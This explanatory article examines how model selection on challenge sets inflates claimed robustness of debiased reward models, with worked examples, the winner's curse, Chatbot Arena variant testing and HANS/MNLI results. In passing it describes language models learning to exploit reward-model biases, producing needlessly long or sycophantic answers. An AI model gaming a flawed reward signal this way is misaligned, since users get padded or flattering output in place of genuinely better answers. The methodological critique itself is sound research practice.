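# How Model Selection Inflates Reported Gains Against Unknown Biases, and What It Means for Reward Models

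## What is being claimed when a reward model is said to resist unknown biases?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a response to a prompt by how much people would prefer it. Developers train reward models on preferences from human annotators or other AI systems. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, list the main uses: the score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), filter training data, or pick the best of several answers that a language model has drafted.

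Reward models pick up biases, meaning that they rely on features that accompany right answers in the training data but do not make an answer right. Length is the standard example. If a reward model gives extra credit for length, the language model trained on its scores learns to write needlessly long answers. Researchers have proposed many debiasing methods and claim that some of them protect even against biases nobody named in advance. This claim is harder to test than it looks, because a researcher who trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has used the test to build the model, even if no test example appeared in training.

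### How length gets into the scores

To build a reward model, a developer usually takes an existing language model and adds a small linear layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$ with two responses, one that the annotator chose ($y_c$) and one that the annotator rejected ($y_r$). Most reward models learn from such pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the loss for one pair, the quantity that training drives down, as

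$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability that the annotator picks $y_c$. If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Only the difference counts, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

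The formula has no term for quality. A reward model can lower its loss by using any feature of a response that helps predict the annotator's choice, including length and formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer response was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 2,500 training pairs, annotators picked the response with list-style structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had it.

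Overall accuracy can hide the effect of a bias. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a plain Bradley-Terry reward model that agreed with annotators on 70.1% of test pairs. When they split the pairs by length, the model was right 80.7% of the time when the longer answer was better and 56.9% of the time when the shorter answer was better. With a different base model, accuracy on the pairs where the shorter answer was better fell to 47.6%, which is below chance. The longer answer was better in 58% of their pairs, so always picking it would score 58%.

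A reward model's bias does not always follow so directly from its training data. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained on a dataset in which the chosen examples were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, counting the prompt). Their plain reward model still tended to score longer responses higher, with a correlation of 0.53 between length and score on a separate benchmark. Length may predict the choice within some kinds of pairs though not on average, or the underlying language model may have its own bias toward length. We cannot tell which from these numbers.

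A preference for longer answers is not always a mistake. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often want a thorough answer, and a correction can overshoot. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that several recent reward models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, now give correct answers lower scores for being wordy. They also describe two biases that earlier work had not characterized: a sensitivity to the order in which answers appear, and a preference for or against the writing style of particular language models. Researchers keep finding new biases, which is the practical reason for wanting a method that does not require knowing them in advance.

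### Data splits and the choices a researcher makes

Researchers split their data into three sets. The model learns from the training data. Researchers keep the validation data out of training and use them to compare versions of the model. They should use the test data only once, at the end, to score the version they have already chosen.

Data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they come from a different source, where the link between surface features and right answers may differ. A challenge set is an out-of-distribution test designed so that a model relying on a particular bias gives wrong answers. *RM-Bench* (2024) contains a well-known one, which presents each response in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting) and pairs every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one. The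 right answer has the richer style on the Easy split, the styles match on Normal, and the wrong answer has the richer style on Hard. The plain reward model of Wang and colleagues scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard.

The researcher also makes choices before and during training that the model does not learn from data. A hyperparameter is a setting such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model), the number of passes over the data, or the strength of a debiasing term. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. A random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, which determines the initial values of newly added weights and the order of the examples. Model selection is any choice among trained candidates, whether they differ in hyperparameters, checkpoint, seed, architecture or variant of the method.

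These choices are routine, and researchers often make them by looking at results. *RLBFF* (2025) searched over three learning rates for its reward models and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps. Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data, but *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) kept to one pass only after trying longer schedules, and Malik and colleagues found that more than one pass can help.

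Changing only the random seed can change a model's score. In experiments in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which used a language model and not a reward model, the spread between runs that differed only in seed was about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that were trained on the same data but gave substantially different scores to the same responses.

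The most telling experiment on seeds is an older one, from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). It trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks at each of three sizes, changing only the seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The 25 models in each group were nearly indistinguishable on in-distribution validation data, where their accuracies had a standard deviation of between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when picking the best of 16 sampled answers, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on both of the tasks compared. In-distribution validation is therefore a poor guide to which candidate will behave well on unfamiliar data. Researchers need another test to find out, and the challenge set is usually the one at hand.

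### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose a researcher trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss plus a debiasing penalty multiplied by a strength setting, $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the model is an ordinary reward model. The debiased model beats the ordinary one on a test set of answer pairs in which the longer answer is worse. That result can support three different claims, depending on what the researcher did beforehand.

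1. The known-bias claim: the method reduces a bias it was told about. Here the penalty uses length directly, for instance through a label that marks which answer is longer.
2. The tuned-bias claim: the method reduces a bias it was not told about but was tuned on. Here the penalty makes no mention of length, but the researcher chose $\lambda$, the checkpoint or the seed by scores on the longer-is-worse pairs.
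3. The unknown-bias claim: the method reduces a bias that touched neither training nor tuning. Here the penalty makes no mention of length, and the researcher fixed every setting without those pairs and without any other information about length bias.

Only the unknown-bias claim supports the words "unknown bias".

Much good work is explicitly about resisting known biases. Li and colleagues label their training pairs for length, sycophancy and format. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, define five biases in advance and suppress the neurons that track them. Wang and colleagues estimate how each training pair affects the model's losses on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits, then reweight the pairs to raise accuracy on Hard while giving up some on Easy. Accuracy on Hard rises from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged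 over five seeds. This is a real gain on a bias the training procedure targeted.

Other papers make broader claims. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) aim to make reward models robust even when nobody knows which irrelevant features they may exploit. Their method uses a language model to list the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality, and to rewrite answers to be better or worse on one attribute at a time. It also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties, so that remaining differences in style earn no reward. The method doesn't need a list of biases. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) argue from theory that, under certain assumptions about how hidden variables generate text, one can recover the variables that matter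 with or without a stand-in for the irrelevant ones.

Both arguments are about training, so neither can establish the unknown-bias claim alone. A researcher can train a model without using any knowledge of length bias and then choose $\lambda$ by a length test. The claim must therefore also say how the researcher chose the settings.

A bias counts as "unknown" in an experiment if the procedure had no access to information about it, even if researchers already know about it. Length bias, for example, is famous, but it can stand in for an undiscovered bias if the researcher keeps it out of both training and tuning.

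### How trying settings fits a test without training on it

The debiasing strength used in training strongly affects how a reward model ranks responses. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) ranked 50 responses per prompt with reward models trained at different strengths, and the stronger settings moved shorter responses up the ranking. Li and colleagues tried seven values of the strength setting, $\lambda$, between 0.1 and 10. Going from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 10$ raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard from 47.9% to 64.4% and lowered it on Easy from 88.9% to 74.9%. On RewardBench, a different benchmark, accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and dropped significantly at 10. The best setting therefore depends on the test, and a researcher who chooses $\lambda$ by accuracy on the Hard split will get a model suited to that split.

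Now return to the running example, with a penalty that never mentions length. The numbers below are invented, and show percentage accuracy.

| $\lambda$ | Ordinary validation pairs | Longer answer is worse | Flattering answer is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0 | 57 | 60 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 61 | 63 |
| 3 | 69.1 | 68 | 61 |
| 10 | 63.5 | 66 | 54 |

The researcher looks at the longer-is-worse column, keeps $\lambda = 3$, and reports a gain of 11 points on a bias that the method "never saw". This is accurate in one sense, since no update to the model's weights came from the longer-is-worse pairs, but the researcher used those pairs to choose which model to publish. If the researcher had chosen by ordinary validation pairs, they would have picked $\lambda = 1$ and the gain would have been 4 points. The published model gains 1 point on the flattery pairs, which nobody used to select it.

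This is selection leakage, meaning that information about the test bias enters the final model through model selection rather than through training examples. Choosing among 210 candidates (seven strengths, three seeds and ten checkpoints) conveys at most about eight bits about the test pairs, but that is plenty when the only useful information from the test is that the penalty should be stronger. Leakage can also happen without a formal search, as when a researcher drops one variant of a method after a poor result on the challenge set, or copies a value of $\lambda$ from an earlier paper that tuned it there.

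Part of what leaks is luck, because some candidate will happen to suit the particular pairs in the test. Testing on fresh pairs of the same kind would expose that part but not the rest. If $\lambda = 3$ really is a good strength for countering length bias, the model will also do well on new longer-is-worse pairs, and the tuned-bias claim will be true. But that claim is only about length, and this experiment has not measured how well a user can expect the model to do on a bias that nobody has thought of.

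Much of the evidence on the size of the problem comes from older classification tasks, such as natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). This evidence is relevant to reward models because researchers train and tune debiased reward models in similar ways, sometimes against the same biases. For example, Shinoda and colleagues took one of their five biases, word overlap, from work on such language-understanding tasks.

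## How does choosing among models inflate the reported gain?

In the invented example above, choosing $\lambda$ by the longer-is-worse pairs instead of by ordinary validation raised the reported gain from 4 points to 11. The extra 7 points may come partly from luck with the particular test pairs and partly from a real fit to length bias, which would also appear on fresh pairs. A standard formula gives the gain expected from luck.

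### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose 20 reward models are each right on 70% of all the answer pairs a test could contain. A researcher scores them on 1,000 pairs. The standard error of each score, meaning its typical random error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for accuracy $p$ and $n$ pairs. Here that is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/1000}$, or 1.45 percentage points. Some models will score 69%, others 72%, and the researcher will report the top one.

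If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the highest of $k$ scores is

$$E[\max] = \mu + c_k\,\sigma, \qquad c_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability of a draw below $x$. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general integral, which also covers the second highest score, the third and so on. For the 1,000-pair test the formula gives:

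| Candidates ($k$) | $c_k$ | Expected overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.7 |
| 210 | 2.76 | 4.0 |

The best of 20 identical models appears to be 2.7 points better than it is. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, and most of it comes from the first few.

Real candidates have correlated errors because they are all scored on the same 1,000 pairs. An easy sample raises every score together, so it doesn't help one candidate beat another. Only pairs that some candidates get right and others get wrong can decide the winner. Two independent models with 70% accuracy would differ on 42% of pairs. If any two candidates differ on only 10%, the part of the error that separates them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10/2000}$, or 0.71 points, and the expected luck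 of the best of 20 falls from 2.7 points to 1.3.

Similarity of this kind is common. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Models from a single hyperparameter search on another image dataset were also very similar. Mania and colleagues offer this similarity as one reason why replications with new test images found little or no overfitting to benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Another reason is the size of the test set. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, so a score near 76% has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The same score on a challenge set of 1,000 pairs would have a standard error more than seven times as large.

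Candidates usually differ in true quality as well, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the split. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and $e$ the standard deviation of the errors that differ between them. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is $c_k\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of it is real. With 20 candidates and both $s$ and $e$ at 0.71 points, the expected lead is about 1.9 points, and half of that is luck.

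Hu and Tang tested an extended version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of items. When the items had not been used in any earlier decision, the scores overstated the gains from kept rewrites by an average of 9.1 points with 16 items (9.0 predicted) and 3.2 points with 64 items (3.8 predicted). The prediction was off by several points in individual settings. The overstatement built up when the same items were used over many rounds. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on unused items when the selection set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

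The effect is usually smaller on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. The largest overestimate was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks, but small benchmarks don't always produce large overestimates. On a 114-task benchmark where one model scored well above the rest, the estimate was only 0.18 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, it was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

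When the true gain is small, one or two points of luck can reverse the verdict. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues searched for better prompts for eleven language models and scored the candidates on math and law questions in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). Reporting the winner's score on the questions used to pick it overstated performance by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. For one model, the winning prompt appeared to raise math accuracy from 19.6% to 21.4%, but the reference value for the tuned model was 19.3%, below its starting accuracy. Not all of the gap between 21.4% and 19.3% is luck, because the reference assumes a softer selection rule that spreads its choice over several prompts.

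Scoring the winner again on new items from the same source removes the inflation. Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, ranked the models on one half, and rescored them on the other. The leader's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. Each half has half the tasks, so this is about 1.4 times the effect of luck on the full benchmark. Using more items also helps, but slowly, because halving the effect of luck takes four times as many items.

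Fresh test pairs don't correct for choosing the best random seed. Suppose a reward model's accuracy varied from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, twice the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found roughly that ratio for a language model. The best of five seeds would then be a little over 3 points better than the average seed, and fresh pairs would confirm the gain because that model really is better. But someone who reruns the method with a new seed should expect the average. Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish the score of one winning candidate from the expected performance of the procedure that produced it. A claim about a debiasing method is about the procedure, so testing it requires new training runs as well as fresh test pairs. New runs matter most on challenge sets such as HANS, a natural language inference test on which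 results can differ widely between seeds.

### Settings that fit the tested bias

The accuracies below are invented, and they are exact, as if each test had an unlimited number of pairs, so luck cannot affect them. The researcher can test for bias A but never sees the column for bias B, because nobody has thought of that bias.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Bias A | Bias B (unseen) | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
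| 0 | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 58 | 79.5 |
| 1 | 70 | 57 | 78 |
| 2 | 73 | 52 | 74 |

The researcher could choose $\lambda$ in several ways, and the method looks very different under each.

| Rule for choosing | $\lambda$ chosen | Gain on A | Gain on B | Change on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on bias A | 2 | +13 | −3 | −6 |
| Highest accuracy on ordinary pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
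| Strongest setting that costs at most one point on ordinary pairs | 0.5 | +6 | +3 | −0.5 |

Choosing a model by its score on bias A is oracle selection, which means selecting by scores on data from the test distribution. It produces a 13-point gain that would hold up on any number of fresh bias-A pairs. But the chosen model does worse on bias B than a model with no debiasing, and only a test for a different bias would reveal this.

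Choosing a model by its accuracy on ordinary pairs is in-distribution validation. A weakness of this rule is that it rejects the debiasing method here. A biased feature helps predict the annotator's choice on ordinary pairs, so a model that stops using the feature will often lose some accuracy there. If a researcher rejects every model that loses accuracy, the one they choose may still have the bias.

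The one-point rule deliberately accepts a small loss. It is a form of blind selection, which means choosing without data on the test bias or knowledge of what it is. The rule assumes that more debiasing is better until the loss becomes noticeable, and it needs only ordinary pairs. With an allowance of two points instead of one, it would pick $\lambda = 1$, for gains of 10 points on A and 2 on B. Because the allowance affects the result, the researcher must fix it before looking at bias A. Otherwise, information about A can leak in through the choice of allowance instead of the choice of $\lambda$.

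B will not necessarily behave as it does in this table. Tuning on A would help with B too if both biases responded to $\lambda$ in the same way, but there is evidence that biases can respond differently. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes the earlier finding of a Whac-a-Mole effect, in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models can have the same problem, and that a correction for length is most likely to shift the pressure onto sycophancy and expressed confidence. It also cites a study in which two length corrections weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. Fein and colleagues found overshoot in models corrected for verbosity, which is a similar case of too strong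 a setting.

Scores on bias A are so useful for tuning because they may contain information that ordinary data lacks. *Peel, Don't Whack* cites a theoretical result that two causal models can produce identical training data but differ in which feature keeps predicting the right answer elsewhere. Ordinary validation can't distinguish between them. A handful of pairs from the test bias might, so a result obtained with those pairs is a poor guide to performance on unknown biases.

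### Splitting the reported gain

Write $\hat a(m)$ for the accuracy that model $m$ scores on the test for bias A, and $a(m)$ for the accuracy it would have on unlimited pairs of that kind. Let $m_0$ be the model without debiasing, $m_{\text{blind}}$ the candidate that a blind rule picks, and $m_{\text{test}}$ the candidate with the best test score. The reported gain is then

$$\hat a(m_{\text{test}}) - \hat a(m_0) = \underbrace{a(m_{\text{blind}}) - a(m_0)}_{\text{blind-selection gain}} + \underbrace{a(m_{\text{test}}) - a(m_{\text{blind}})}_{\text{value of target information}} + \underbrace{L}_{\text{winner's luck}}$$

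where $L$ is the random error in the winner's score minus the random error in the baseline's score:

$$L = \big[\hat a(m_{\text{test}}) - a(m_{\text{test}})\big] - \big[\hat a(m_0) - a(m_0)\big]$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any experiment. In the four-setting example with the one-point rule, it gives $13 = 6 + 7 + 0$. If the winner had happened to score 74.2% on a finite test and the baseline exactly 60%, it would be $14.2 = 6 + 7 + 1.2$. Only the 6 points are evidence for the unknown-bias claim, and only for one bias. The other 7 are a real improvement for someone who knows about bias A and can tune against it.

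The split depends on the blind rule, so a paper that reports a blind-selection gain must name its rule. With in-distribution validation as the rule, the same result splits as $13 = 0 + 13 + 0$. In the earlier example with $\lambda$ up to 10, ordinary validation gave 4 of the 11 points if we ignore error in those scores, and the other 7 are an unknown mix of target information and luck.

The value of target information can be negative. On a small test, noise may lead the researcher to choose a candidate that is truly worse on bias A than the blind choice but scores better by luck. If the claim is about a method rather than a single trained model, $a(m)$ should be an average over training runs, which moves the advantage of a good seed into the luck term.

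Fresh pairs for bias A remove only $L$. Adding noise to test scores or limiting how often a researcher can check them can also reduce the effect of luck, but the researcher can still see from a single look at the bias-A column that $\lambda = 2$ beats $\lambda = 0.5$.

### Why unequal searches favor the debiasing method

A researcher reports a debiasing method's gain relative to a baseline, usually empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training that minimizes average error without debiasing. The inflation from selection cancels only if the debiasing method and the baseline gain equally from it, and often they don't.

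Part of the inflation comes from trying more candidates for the debiasing method than for ERM. Suppose a researcher trains five ERM models with different seeds and 20 debiased models, five seeds at each of four strengths. If all 25 models are equally good and their errors are independent, the best ERM score on the 1,000-pair test will be 1.7 points too high on average and the best debiased score 2.7 points too high, so the debiasing method will appear to be one point better.

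Even when both methods get the same number of runs, reporting only the best run favors the method whose results vary more. If five runs of each method have the same average accuracy, but the standard deviation across runs is 1 point for ERM and 4 points for the debiasing method, the best debiased run has an expected advantage of $1.16 \times (4 - 1)$, or about 3.5 points, over the best ERM run.

Selecting a model with target information can also help more when the method has a strength setting. In the four-setting example, changing $\lambda$ moves accuracy on bias A from 60% to 73%. ERM has no such setting, and changing its learning rate may hardly affect accuracy on bias A. A strength setting is an advantage for a known bias, but for an unknown bias nobody has the scores needed to choose its value.

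In the classic study of these problems, *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) showed that a researcher can overfit hyperparameters just as a model can overfit its training data. In one experiment, they generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier's hyperparameters by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data to estimate the error. The estimated error fell at every step of tuning, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, because later changes fit random quirks of the sample.

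Having more settings to tune made this worse. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of the classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version had one sensitivity setting for all input features, and the flexible version had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version can always copy the simple one, so with perfect selection it could never do worse. In practice, the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version did on only one. On a heart disease dataset, the flexible version looked better by the criterion used for tuning, yet its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version. Noise in selection can therefore both inflate the winner's score and lead the researcher to a worse model.

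Cawley and Talbot also measured what happens when researchers choose the hyperparameters on all the data before splitting it for evaluation. This gave a lower estimated error on all 13 datasets than repeating the selection inside each split. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 points and was often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

They found a further bias in a common shortcut, in which researchers tune on the first five splits of a dataset and use the median of the chosen settings for every split. Under unbiased evaluation, three classifiers were practically tied. When only one of them used the shortcut, it scored significantly better than the other two. Using the shortcut for all classifiers was also unfair, because it helped some more than others. On the heart disease data, it lowered one classifier's error by 1.0 point and another's by 0.3. The shortcut helped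 most when a classifier's selection procedure was noisiest, since taking the median hid how badly that procedure performs on a single dataset. These were small datasets and older classifiers, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to reward models, but the mechanism does not depend on the type of model.

### Submitting many variants to Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many private variants on the site and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released its Llama 4 models.

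Two identical copies of one model, submitted to measure the effect, scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The error ranges overlapped in both comparisons, so the second cannot show how much of the 38-point difference came from quality and how much from luck.

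The size of the advantage from many submissions is in dispute. Singh and colleagues estimated it by simulation, but their paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena, the organization that runs the site, replied that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation the simulation assumes. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, reports negligible differences when the variants are identical.

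Arena is right that the result depends on the assumed variation, as the term $c_k\sigma$ shows, and that fresh votes remove luck. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. But fresh votes come from the same kind of users, so if a developer picks a variant because those users like its style, the variant will keep its lead however many of them vote.

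Singh and colleagues have some evidence that models can improve this narrowly. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. However, the experiment changed how the model was trained, not how it was selected. Arena also objects that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment does not measure what a developer could gain on the live site.

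## How much did tuning on HANS add to gains in natural language inference?

One research group has published scores for the same debiasing method on HANS, a challenge set for natural language inference, with and without tuning on HANS. The difference between the scores shows what the tuning contributed. Other studies measured how much a HANS score can vary with the choice of stopping point, random seed or checkpoint.

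### MNLI and HANS

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The right answer is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, the premise "You outwitted me" contradicts the hypothesis "You have never outwitted me".

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a collection of 433,000 such pairs. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) explains that the premises come from ten sources of written and spoken English, and that crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and labels. About 393,000 pairs are for training. Researchers usually validate on about 9,800 "matched" pairs, which come from the same sources as the training pairs, or on a similar number of "mismatched" pairs from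 other sources.

In MNLI, a hypothesis that uses only words from its premise usually follows from that premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs where this rule of thumb gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can handle them by learning a separate rule about negation. McCoy and colleagues built HANS to detect models that rely on word overlap in any of three ways.

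| Heuristic | The model assumes that a premise implies | Example where this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

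HANS has 30,000 pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 sentence templates. Each of the three heuristics has ten templates, five in which the premise implies the hypothesis and five in which it doesn't. There are only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", and the second covers both "neutral" and "contradiction". All three heuristics lead to the answer "entailment", so a model that follows them gives that answer to every pair and scores exactly 50%. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, and most of the accuracies were below 10% on the pairs where the heuristics fail.

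### How product of experts and debiased focal loss work

The experiments below mostly use BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers fine-tune (train further) on MNLI. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, proposed two ways to stop BERT from learning a known bias. Both need a second, much weaker "bias-only" model that is given only the biased features. For HANS, these include whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words, and whether it is a complete phrase of the premise. Those are the three HANS heuristics, so these known-bias methods use detailed information about the test bias even before any tuning.

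Let $p_M(k)$ be the probability that the main model gives to label $k$, $p_B(k)$ the probability from the bias-only model, and $y$ the correct label. Product of experts multiplies the two sets of probabilities, rescales them to sum to one, and trains the main model on the result:

$$p_C(k) = \frac{p_B(k)\,p_M(k)}{\sum_j p_B(j)\,p_M(j)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PoE}} = -\log p_C(y)$$

Suppose the main model gives each of the three labels a probability of 1/3. Its loss alone would be 1.10. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is 0.9 and the loss is 0.11, so the main model learns little from this pair. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0 and the pair has a large effect on training. The main model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose labels the biased features don't predict. After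 training, the researcher discards the bias-only model.

Debiased focal loss uses the bias-only model to set a weight for each pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFL}} = -\big(1 - p_B(y)\big)^{\gamma} \log p_M(y)$$

The focusing parameter $\gamma$ is a strength setting, like $\lambda$ in the earlier examples, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training. If the bias-only model assigns probability 0.9 to a pair's correct label, the pair's weight is 0.01 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.001 at $\gamma = 3$. If it assigns probability 0.05, the pair keeps most of its weight, with 0.90 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.86 at $\gamma = 3$.

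### Who selected on the test set, and for which method

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues assume that the researcher has no data from outside the training distribution. They point out that HANS has no development set (a separate portion for tuning), so it is hard to choose a value like $\gamma$. They also write that Clark and colleagues, following earlier work, selected models on the test set.

The original paper confirms this, but for only one of its methods. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) compared four debiasing methods. The first two were product of experts and reweighting, which is debiased focal loss with $\gamma = 1$. The third, Learned-Mixin, is a product of experts in which the main model learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each pair. The main model can learn to give it no weight, so the fourth method, Learned-Mixin+H, adds a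 penalty against this. The strength of the penalty is the only setting they tuned. They considered tuning on a development set with a related but different shift, but none of their datasets had one, so they tuned on the test set, as two earlier papers on visual question answering had done. They call this "an important caveat" to the results for that method.

Adding the penalty to Learned-Mixin and choosing the penalty's weight on HANS raised the HANS score by 2.2 points, from 64.0% to 66.2%. The tuned method, Learned-Mixin+H, still scored 3 points below untuned reweighting, which reached 69.2%. Product of experts scored 67.9%, and BERT without debiasing scored 62.4%.

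The same practice mattered more on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading comprehension test that adds misleading sentences to each passage. On the harder version of the test, the score was 42.5 without debiasing, 47.2 with product of experts, 42.3 with Learned-Mixin and 51.8 with Learned-Mixin+H, which adds the tuned penalty. All of Learned-Mixin+H's 9.3-point gain over no debiasing depended on that penalty, whose weight was chosen using test scores. The chosen weight was 2.0, against 0.03 for HANS and 0.005 for some synthetic tests. With a 400-fold range, a researcher without test scores would have had little idea which weight to use.

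### What a sweep of five values added

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report results for debiased focal loss at its default setting and after tuning on HANS. The MNLI column shows accuracy on matched validation pairs, and the HANS scores are averages over four runs.

| Method | MNLI | HANS | Gain on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.51 | 61.88 | |
| Product of experts | 84.19 | 66.31 | +4.4 |
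| Debiased focal loss, default $\gamma = 2$ | 83.95 | 69.26 | +7.4 |
| Debiased focal loss, $\gamma = 3$ chosen on HANS | 82.76 | 71.95 | +10.1 |

They tried $\gamma$ at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and kept the value with the best HANS score. This tuning increased the gain from 7.4 points to 10.1, but lowered the MNLI score by a further 1.2 points.

If the blind rule is to use the default, the 10.1-point gain splits into 7.4 points from the default and 2.7 from target information and luck combined. Luck is probably the smaller part of the 2.7. The four runs at $\gamma = 3$ had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.7. If all five settings were equally good and each average had that error, the best of the five would look about 0.8 points too good by chance. The rest of the 2.7 points would then be a real fit to HANS that new runs would reproduce.

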